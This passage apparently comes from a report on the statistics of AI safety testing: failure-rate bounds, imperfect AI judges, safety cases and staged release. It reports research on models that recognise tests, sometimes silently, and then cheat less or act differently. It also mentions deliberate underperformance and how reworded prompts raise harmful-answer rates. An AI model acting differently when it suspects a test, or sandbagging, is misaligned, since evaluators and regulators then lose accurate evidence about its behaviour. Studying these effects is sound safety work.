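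A safety claim nearly always concerns a wider population of prompts than the test set, since users won't send the exact test prompts. If a model refuses each of 300 prompts on 100 separate runs, the test yields 30,000 refusals. But if the model would always refuse some prompts and never refuse others, the upper bound on the failure rate for similar prompts is still about 1%, because the test included only 300 of them.

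### Test prompts and real requests

Even generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark. Suppose a model passes a test of 3,000 independent English prompts but answers every dangerous request written in a certain other language. If a fifth of real dangerous requests are in that language, the model will fail on at least 20% of dangerous requests in deployment. The 0.1% bound still holds for prompts like those in the test.

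To apply a test result to real use, testers need a *linking assumption*, a stated reason why the test predicts real use. For example, they might assume that no kind of request is more than ten times as common in real use as in the test, and that the model responds to each kind the same way in both. The failure rate in real use can then be at most ten times the rate in the test, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 1%. No such multiplier exists if the test leaves out even one kind of request that users send.

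Kaur compared prompts from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The comparison measured similarity in wording and, separately, in meaning as represented by a neural network. On both measures, prompts from the same benchmark were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as they differed from real use, so agreement between them would not show that either was representative.

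Kaur acknowledges that this evidence is limited because the 9,089 queries come from ordinary use, and a benchmark of attacks should look different. The comparison can't show whether AdvBench resembles real attackers' requests, which is what matters for a limit on misuse. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

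Tests of dangerous capabilities need a linking assumption too, because testers use harmless substitutes for the real task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that failure on the substitute is reassuring only if anyone who could do the dangerous task could also do the substitute. They argue that regulators should make developers publish and justify such assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the justification is inadequate. Even without a requirement to stop development, publishing the assumptions would give critics specific claims to test.

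### Answers that change from run to run

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. *The Instability of Safety* covers three small models besides Llama 3.1 8B, each tested on 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures with five random seeds. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the response changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full help. At a temperature of zero, which should remove nearly all the randomness, responses to an average of 7.8% of prompts still changed category across the five seeds, compared with 19.4% at a temperature of 1.0.

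Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while the few prompts about self-harm were very stable. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to frontier models.

The binomial formula remains valid despite this randomness. If testers choose prompts at random and run each one once, at the settings that users will have, the measured failure rate already includes the randomness. A test at temperature zero may overstate or understate the failure rate if the released product uses another setting. In the same experiment, full compliance was lowest at the highest temperature, possibly because some answers were less coherent.

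Repeated runs are still useful for estimating how much an attacker would gain by trying again. Among the prompts that any of the four models fully answered, the median prompt needed about two attempts. For a fixed number of trials, though, new prompts give a better estimate of the average failure rate than repeats do.

Small changes in wording also matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the Princeton study, covers 15 models, up from 14, and also tests five rewordings of each task's instructions. Its consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its five runs that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36.

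Consistency was low across all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of releases. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse with reworded instructions. The tasks were ordinary ones, such as web research and customer service, so the results don't measure how often a model gives dangerous help. But they suggest that testers should vary the wording of a dangerous request before concluding that a model will refuse it.

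### Graders that miss harmful answers

If an AI judge recognises only a share s of the harmful answers, and its misses are random, the failure rate it reports is s × p instead of the true rate p. After n trials with no reported failures, the upper bound is therefore

p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

With 3,000 trials and a judge that catches half of the harmful answers, the bound is 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Testers who know that catch rate can get the bound back to 0.1% by running 6,000 trials.

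Testers who don't know what share of harmful answers the judge detects may be confident in the wrong failure rate. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers in 10,000 trials and the judge reports 50 of them. The apparent failure rate is 0.5%, with a 95% interval from about 0.37% to 0.66%, which excludes the true rate of 1%. More trials would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. If the judge misses every harmful answer of one type, perhaps because it can't recognise a dangerous chemical procedure, no number of trials would give a bound for that type.

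A judge can also reject safe answers. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of them, a perfectly safe model will have about six false alarms in 3,000 trials and almost never pass a zero-failure test. Human experts can remove these false alarms by checking every flagged answer. To find out whether the judge misses harmful answers, they also have to check a sample of the answers it passed or give it answers already known to be harmful.

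Judges can disagree substantially. In *The Instability of Safety*, two AI judges graded the same 35,005 responses under the same instructions. One found full compliance with a harmful request in 1,955 responses (5.6%), and the other in 2,915 (8.3%). No human graded the responses, so the experiment can't show which judge was more accurate. One judge also sometimes gave different grades to identical text.

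Questions with fixed answers have errors too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer service benchmark because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24.

### Models that recognise tests

The calculations so far assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It often identified tests by their format, such as an exam-style question.

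A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of tests in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. Testers who searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that Opus 4.6 recognised tests less often than Opus 4.5.

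Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which Schoen and colleagues added or removed reasoning about being tested and found that this changed how often models acted covertly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a line calling the task a benchmark of behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on a single task, which peralice chose because it seemed likely to show an effect.

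By contrast, all six models in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score, but a correct description of the test's purpose raised the score substantially, and a wrong one lowered it substantially. A model that guesses a test's purpose wrongly may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

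Developers have not yet measured the effect of evaluation awareness well enough to correct for it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The report had little information on whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

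More trials can't solve this problem. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests in real use but to none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the test prompts, its measured failure rate will be about 0.1%, and it will pass the 299-trial test for a 1% limit about three times in four. A longer test would estimate the 0.1% more precisely. If the model recognises every prompt, it will pass a test of any length. Kaur adds that when a model adopts a single policy for all tests, every result depends on that policy, so the trials are far from independent.

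### Controls with known answers

A *positive control* is a model that testers already know to have the dangerous capability or behaviour. If their method can't find the problem in the control, failing to find it in a new model is weak evidence that the new model doesn't have it. Kaur writes that developers often build such models, but that almost none report how often their tests detect the danger.

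The control needs enough trials of its own. If all ten campaigns against it succeed, the testers can be 95% confident that their method works at least 74% of the time on that model.

To check whether a test can detect hidden misbehaviour, researchers can train a control model to have a secret objective and see whether testers discover it. However, any control may be easier to catch than the model under test. If the control doesn't recognise tests but the model under test does, the method will look more sensitive than it is. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers a version of the model without safety training and letting them train it further, which would help show what a determined human could get the model to do. They know of no way to show that testers have found everything a model can do if the model deliberately underperforms.

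### Secret prompts and realistic traffic

Keeping test prompts secret stops models with web access from looking up the answers and stops developers from training on the prompts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a public test of web research and decrypted its answers. But secrecy doesn't make a test look like ordinary use. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recognised private tests about as easily as public ones.

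Williams and colleagues used real conversations to try to remove the clues that reveal a test. They took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled these replies as tests about as often as it did real traffic. When the frequency of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

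The method was less reliable at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst error was in predicting how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. A regulator with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have passed the model based on that forecast. The main cause seems to have been a mismatch between the simulated and real software, which OpenAI says it has since addressed.

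Old traffic can't include requests that people will make only once a more capable model exists, and it contains few dangerous ones. If one conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, a million conversations would supply about 100 relevant trials, and observing no failures in them would give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate for dangerous conversations. Realistic traffic is therefore suitable for testing for common faults, such as deception about tool use, but testers still need purpose-written attacks to test for rare misuse.

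Outsiders could use public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, and their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's private data.

Some tests will remain recognisable as tests however realistic the setting is. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes clues in the environment, which testers can remove, from clues in the task itself. Developers probably don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks that worry safety researchers, so such a task is itself good evidence of a test.

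### Testing again after changes

Changes to a model's instructions, tools or filters can alter its failure rate, as can changes to the model itself. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more during the life of a single release than between successive releases, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time even if the model stays the same, because the software and data around it change.

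A regulator could require new trials whenever a developer changes the model or its safeguards, and at fixed intervals in between. Repeating every expert campaign after each small update would be too slow. A short automated non-inferiority test against the approved version could identify which updates need full trials, but it would miss any new weakness that its prompts don't cover.

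## Failures too rare to observe before release

Even if testers fixed all of these faults, some failures would still be too rare for a practical test to rule out. Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft.

### Flight software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. To see a single failure, testers would have to run one computer for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 of them for 114 years. One failure would also give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

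Requiring a system to fail no more than once in a billion hours can be reasonable. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years.

Engineers had hoped to shorten the testing by fixing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the aviation requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, and each later one takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems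 in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. An AI developer that patches each successful attack its testers find can expect similar diminishing returns.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years would shrink to 1.3 years. Testing for AI misuse partly fits this exception. The model in the earlier example received 10,000 dangerous requests a year, and testers could send it that many prompts in a day, but writing that many independent prompts and grading the answers correctly is much harder.

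Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much a clean record should reassure somebody who starts with no opinion about a system. If it has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would require observing a billion such hours first. Anyone who gives a system an even chance of lasting a million hours after testing it for only 1,000 must have largely believed this before the test began.

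According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical class of software but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate through such testing.

### Self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the US cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a company would have to drive self-driving cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. Kalra and Paddock estimated that some safety claims would take hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate, and that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive them. They concluded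 that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached the smaller figure. By June 2026 its robotaxis had driven about 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, but they did so on public roads after release. The company reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. Analysts cite as a limitation that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

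Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so Waymo could make this comparison with far fewer miles than it would need to compare deaths. AI testers could also count a milder and more common failure, such as partial help with a dangerous task. Similarly, Kaur points out that a grader that also counts borderline answers records a higher failure rate, which a test of practical size may be able to measure. A regulator could then accept a low rate of mild failures as evidence that severe ones are even rarer. It would have to check that the two rates rise and fall together in earlier models, since a developer might train a model to avoid mild failures without making severe ones less likely.

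### The limit of 100,000 trials

Kaur calculates how rare a failure can be before a clean test stops being informative. As in the loss-ratio rule, the unsafe model fails at rate p and the safe one fails half as often, but here a clean test counts as informative if it at least halves the odds that the model is unsafe.

Each clean trial multiplies those odds by (1 − p)/(1 − p/2), which is close to 1 − p/2 when p is small. After n clean trials, the odds have shrunk by a factor of roughly e^(−np/2). Setting this equal to one half and solving for p gives

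p ≈ 2 × ln(2) / n

If an unsafe model fails less often than about once in 72,000 requests (0.0014%), even 100,000 independent trials without a failure can't halve the odds that the tested model is unsafe.

The evidence weakens gradually around this boundary. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the test. If an unsafe model would fail in 0.001% of trials, just below the boundary, 100,000 trials without a failure reduce the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to 38%. If an unsafe model would fail in only 0.0001% of trials, the same result reduces that probability only to 49%.

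The boundary also depends on the standard of evidence. With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, it rises to about 0.009%. Comparing the unsafe model with one that never fails would lower the original boundary to 0.0007%. Kaur doesn't claim that models help with biological or chemical weapons at rates below the boundary, because nobody has measured those rates reliably.

A failure can be strong evidence that a model is unsafe even when a clean result is almost uninformative. If the unsafe rate is 0.001%, a clean run on 520 prompts reduces the odds that a model is unsafe by about 0.3%, while a single failure nearly doubles them. Testers therefore have good reason to keep looking for rare failures. For hazards below the boundary, Kaur recommends that the field stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Researchers have also looked for ways to get more information from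 each trial.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A test usually records whether each answer was harmful, not how likely a harmful answer was. Two queries that both draw refusals may have very different chances of drawing a harmful answer next time, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to predict what will happen when a model receives many more queries than testers tried.

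"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" ranks the test queries by their probability of producing the harmful behaviour and measures how that probability rises towards the top of the ranking. In its data, the logarithm of the probability usually shrank by about the same factor each time the group of top queries was narrowed tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries each produce the behaviour at least once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶) and the riskiest 0.1% at least once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the riskiest 0.01% will produce the behaviour at least once in about 460 attempts, and the riskiest 0.001% at least once in about 60. Developers could therefore use a test of 1,000 queries to predict that one of the next 100,000 will succeed about once in 60 attempts, even if the riskiest query they tested succeeded only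 about once in 10,000.

*Extreme value theory* explains this pattern. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues fit their trend to only the ten riskiest test queries, because the safer ones contain little information about the extremes.

To test the method, they had an AI model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used up to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the riskiest of up to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. But the new method's average error was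 a factor of about 50, so its misses were often large.

Measuring a probability of one in a million by repeating a query would take millions of answers. In most of the experiments, the researchers instead calculated the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, using the probabilities it assigns to each word. This is quick, but it ignores other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. These predictions were correct in 75% of cases.

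A regulator could accept such a forecast as a reason to delay a release, or to let a developer move from a small trial to a somewhat larger one. About a third of the forecasts were too low, so accepting one as proof of safety would be unwise. The main assumption to check is that users' queries will come from the same population as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, who could find queries far riskier than the trend predicts.

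### Sampling from an unsafe version

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often repeating a query is enough to turn a refusal into a harmful answer. They sent 313 harmful queries to five small open models, without tricks to get past the safeguards. They first recorded each model's answer when it always picks the most likely next word, then drew 10,000 random answers to every query. The table shows the share of queries that received at least one harmful answer.

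| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of queries with a harmful answer rose 6-fold for the first model and about 60-fold for the last. These percentages are the share of queries that would eventually produce a harmful answer if someone repeated them thousands of times. The 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore not the share of users who would receive a harmful answer.

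Errors by the AI judge could account for some of the increase. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of queries that produce only safe answers would appear to produce a harmful one at least once in 10,000 tries. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute, so the researchers developed an estimate that needs less, using *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that pushes it towards harmful answers. They draw answers to a query from this version and weight each harmful one by the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate on that query.

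Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers half the time, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 250 answers are harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.01% for the original model. Ordinary sampling, which draws answers from the original model, would probably find no harmful answers in 500 attempts. In the experiments, the weighted estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match those from ordinary sampling.

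The unsafe version has to produce the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. If it almost never produces one kind, the estimate will usually miss that kind and come out too low. Testers can check the estimates against thousands of ordinary samples only for failures common enough to appear in them. Testers also need the model's weights, so for most frontier models the developer would have to run the test or give outsiders special access.

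With those checks, a regulator setting a limit for particular dangerous requests could accept far fewer answers per query. It would still need many different queries, because wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another AI model rewrite 309 of the queries in 25 ways each without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful rewording raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

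The researchers then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risks among the rest, and the predictions were close. They split the rewordings at random, so both groups mostly contained versions of the same queries. Predicting the risk of queries on entirely new subjects would be harder.

### Adding up harmful answers

The two previous methods give estimates that could be too high or too low. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) instead calculate a lower bound on the failure rate for a given prompt.

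A language model writes an answer in small pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance that the model will write that answer. The method searches the branches that look most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Because the total includes only some of the harmful answers, the true failure rate must be at least that high, though a poor search makes this bound less useful.

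In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, which showed only that the failure rate was below about 5%. A search for harmful answers found some with a combined probability of about one in 2.4 million. The true failure rate for that prompt could be anywhere between these two figures.

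The method can therefore show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. If the lower bound is above the regulator's limit for a prompt, the regulator can reject the model without allowing for sampling error. If the lower bound is below the limit, the actual rate could still be much higher. In principle, testers could get an upper bound by subtracting the total probability of the harmless answers from 1, but there are far too many answers to explore, so the upper bound has to come from ordinary sampling. The regulator would also have to check the judge. In the explosives experiment, the judge was a search for the names of three acids, which could flag a useless answer and miss a dangerous one.

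The bound covers only one prompt, but a regulator usually wants a bound for a whole population of prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language for defining such a population exactly and drawing prompts from it independently. With this language, the researchers found with 95% confidence that a small Qwen model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under one set of adversarial prompts. An auditor could rerun the same program and see which prompts the claim covers. The guarantee doesn't extend to prompts outside the population the program defines, and proving a very low failure rate still takes as many trials as before.

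### Starting from a partial belief

A short test could support a stronger claim if the regulator already had good reason to think the model was safe. A full Bayesian calculation needs a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could honestly provide one. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, a method from research on software reliability, needs only one belief from the regulator, such as a 90% probability that the failure rate is no more than one in a million. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that belief.

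Write θ for the probability attached to that belief, ε for the low failure rate it describes, and p for the regulator's higher limit. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly ε, the worst rate that fits the belief. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because a model that barely exceeds the limit is the unsafe one most likely to pass. After n clean trials, the probability that the model meets the limit is at least

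θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table applies this to a limit of 0.001%, with ε equal to 0.0001%, or one in a million.

| Initial belief that the rate is at most one in a million | After 10,000 clean trials | After 100,000 | After 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 71% | 94% |
| 90% | 91% | 96% | 99.3% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

A regulator that wants to be 95% sure that the model meets the limit needs about 83,000 trials without a failure if it was 90% sure before testing, and 327,000 if it was 50% sure. Unlike a confidence level, this 95% is the probability that the model meets the limit, but it is only as reliable as the regulator's initial belief.

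It would be hard to justify claiming a 90% chance that a new frontier model fails no more than once in a million requests. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all n of its previous projects. With no other information, they put the chance of success in the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By that formula, a developer could claim 90% after eight earlier models, all known to meet the one-in-a-million standard. But those models would also have been hard to test to that standard, and the new model would have to be similar to them. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining tests with other evidence, such as mathematical proofs and backup versions of the software, would help, but not enough to establish extremely high reliability.

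A regulator could use this method to accept a shorter test when it has strong independent evidence, perhaps because the new model is a small change to a well-understood one. It would have to check that the initial belief didn't come from the same tests, or the calculation would count their results twice.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also collect evidence after release by offering a model to a few customers, monitoring what happens, and then offering it to more. Each real request it monitors is another trial.

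The public is exposed to the model while this evidence accumulates. By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. If those trials are real requests, a model whose failure rate is exactly p will fail about three times on average over that many requests, however small p is. Three offensive jokes may be acceptable in exchange for the evidence, but three complete sets of instructions for a biological weapon would not be, regardless of who paid for the harm.

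Staged release is also a slow way to measure failures on rare kinds of request. At 10,000 dangerous requests a year, a model would take 30 years to receive the 300,000 needed for a limit of 0.001% on the failure rate, but developers replace their models every few months. Monitoring works much better for faults that appear in ordinary conversations, since popular models receive billions of queries a day.

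A regulator could use Littlewood and Strigini's formula to decide how large each stage should be. For someone with no prior opinion, 100,000 clean trials give a 50% chance that the next 100,000 will also be clean and a 90% chance that the next 11,000 will be. A cautious regulator could therefore allow about 11,000 dangerous requests in the next stage and review the results before allowing more. Jones and colleagues suggest updating their forecasts during deployment too, which could alert a developer to failures before they occur.

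Before treating a release stage with no recorded harm as evidence about the next stage, the regulator would have to check that the monitoring detects harm. A filter can miss a harmful answer, and an attack that the answer helped someone plan may happen months later, after the developer has opened access to everyone. The next group of users must also resemble the last, because a clean record with vetted companies is weak evidence about anonymous members of the public.

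A developer can restrict or switch off a model that runs on its own computers if something goes wrong. It can't do this once people have downloaded the weights, because they can keep and share copies indefinitely. It also can't see most of what they ask the model, so releasing the weights provides little monitoring data. The developer could host the model for a trial period first, but the trial would test it with filters and account bans that people who download the weights can avoid. A regulator should therefore allow the release only if tests without those protections provide enough evidence to justify it on their own.

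## How test results enter a safety case

A safety case is a written argument that a model is safe to release. It combines tests, forecasts and monitoring records, since each provides only part of the evidence needed. The argument starts with the claim that the regulator has to accept or reject. The developer divides this claim into narrower ones and supports the narrowest with evidence.

### From the top claim to a test

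An *inability argument* is an argument that a model can't cause serious harm because it lacks the skill. Barrett and colleagues' 2025 study used a template by Goemans and colleagues for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The template's top claim is that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support it: that the model would not give attackers serious help with conventional attacks, even without its safeguards, and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack.

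Test results support the lowest-level claims in a safety case. Suppose testers remove a model's safeguards and give it one attempt at each of 299 hacking tasks drawn at random from a large collection. If it solves none, they can say with 95% confidence that it would solve fewer than 1% of the tasks in the collection. But the regulator wants to know whether the model would help real attackers. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) separate the claim about what the testers measured from the claim about what the measurement means for safety.

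The second step relies on assumptions, which safety engineers write down as *side-claims*. One is that the test tasks are no harder than the work real attackers do. Another is that the testers got the model to perform at its full ability. A doubt about any part of the argument is called a *defeater*. Some defeaters contradict a claim directly, for example news that criminals have already used the model to break into a bank. Others undermine the evidence, for example because the model may have recognised the test. Still others undermine the reasoning, for example because attackers might be able to split a hard task into easy pieces.

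An inability argument suits only models that lack the skill. If a model can already complete a simulated network attack, as Claude Mythos Preview can, its developer would need a *control argument*, which holds that safeguards will stop a capable model from causing harm. The main test result would then be the safeguards' failure rate.

### A probability in the claim and confidence in the argument

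The claim "the failure rate is below 0.1%" contains a probability, and how likely the claim is to be true is a separate question. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sun have been right 19 times out of 20, listeners can be 95% confident in the next one, but the 95% measures the forecaster's reliability, not the weather.

A test's confidence level is valid only if the test's assumptions hold. Suppose a regulator combines a test result with a prior and finds a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.1%, provided that the assumptions hold. If the regulator is 90% sure that they do, the argument supports a probability of only 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%. More trials might raise the 95% to 99.9%, but the result would still be just under 90%, and the regulator would then learn more by checking the assumptions than by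 running further trials.

A developer can make a bold claim, such as "this model poses no cyber risk", or a modest one that states a limit on the probability of a given loss. The modest claim is easier to support. Bloomfield and Rushby's original proposal, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), allows claims that contain a numerical estimate, and confidence in such a claim then reflects uncertainty about that quantity. This form suits a regulator because testers can check a stated limit, whereas "no unacceptable risk" leaves them to guess what would count as a failure.

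### Why each of seven parts needs 99.3%

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and reviewing safety cases. Developers first construct an argument in which every step follows logically. Reviewers then search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and somebody decides whether to accept the doubts that remain. Assessors calculate probabilities only for arguments they have already judged sound.

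Barrett and colleagues applied the method to part of the claim about new kinds of attack. Nobody can test a model's skill at an attack that nobody has imagined, so this part of the argument relies on the developer detecting any new kind of attack and taking the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five, and the company switches the model off within one more. Each subclaim has its own evidence and side-claim, and another side-claim is that there are no delays between the steps, so seven parts need a probability.

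The *product method* multiplies the seven probabilities, which is correct if the parts are independent. The *sum-of-doubts method* adds up the chances that each part is wrong and subtracts the total from 100%. It gives the lowest confidence consistent with the seven figures, and is exact only if no two parts can be wrong at once. (Barrett and colleagues mistakenly describe it as exact for independent doubts.) With made-up probabilities of 60% to 90%, the product method gave a confidence of 17%. The doubts added up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts method gave zero.

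They then worked backwards to find the probability p that each part would need for 95% confidence overall. Under the sum of doubts,

1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929

and under the product method,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927

Both come to about 99.3%, as Barrett and colleagues report.

Complete safety cases are much larger. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) lists six published examples, which contain 110 pieces of evidence on average. If all 110 had to be right and were independent, each would need 99.95% confidence to give 95% confidence overall. At 99.3% each, overall confidence would be 45%.

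For a part of the case that rests on automated trials, about 500 trials without a failure are enough for 99.3% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But no number of prompts can show that executives would switch off a profitable model within a day. To estimate how serious such doubts are, Barrett and colleagues had 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o mini play experts from different fields. The copies judged seven of the template's eight defeaters to be 62% to 73% likely to hold up, including the concern that developers have an incentive to avoid shutdowns. Repeated runs gave similar figures, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the case to remove or reduce most of these doubts.

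### Shared causes and separate arguments

The 99.3% figure depends on how the parts are related. The table shows the possibilities for an argument with seven parts that must all be true.

| Relationship between the parts | Overall confidence if each part is 95% | Needed in each part for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| No two can be wrong at once | 65% | 99.3% |
| Independent | 70% | 99.3% |
| All right or all wrong together | 95% | 95% |

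In the seven-day example, the same team and budget might support the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown. The parts would then tend to succeed or fail together, and each would need between 95% and 99.3%.

Another problem with both methods is that every claim a developer adds lowers the total, so a developer could raise its score by leaving out an awkward assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed the two methods, no longer recommend them for general use. They found that the results were always very low near the top of an argument and hardly depended on its structure. They still consider the methods appropriate for some arguments whose doubts accumulate, and they discuss the seven-day claim in that context.

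When separate arguments support the same claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts about each argument. Suppose hacking tests give 90% confidence that a model can't help attackers, and a study of novices using the model also gives 90%. If the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 10% × 10% = 1%, so the overall confidence is 99%.

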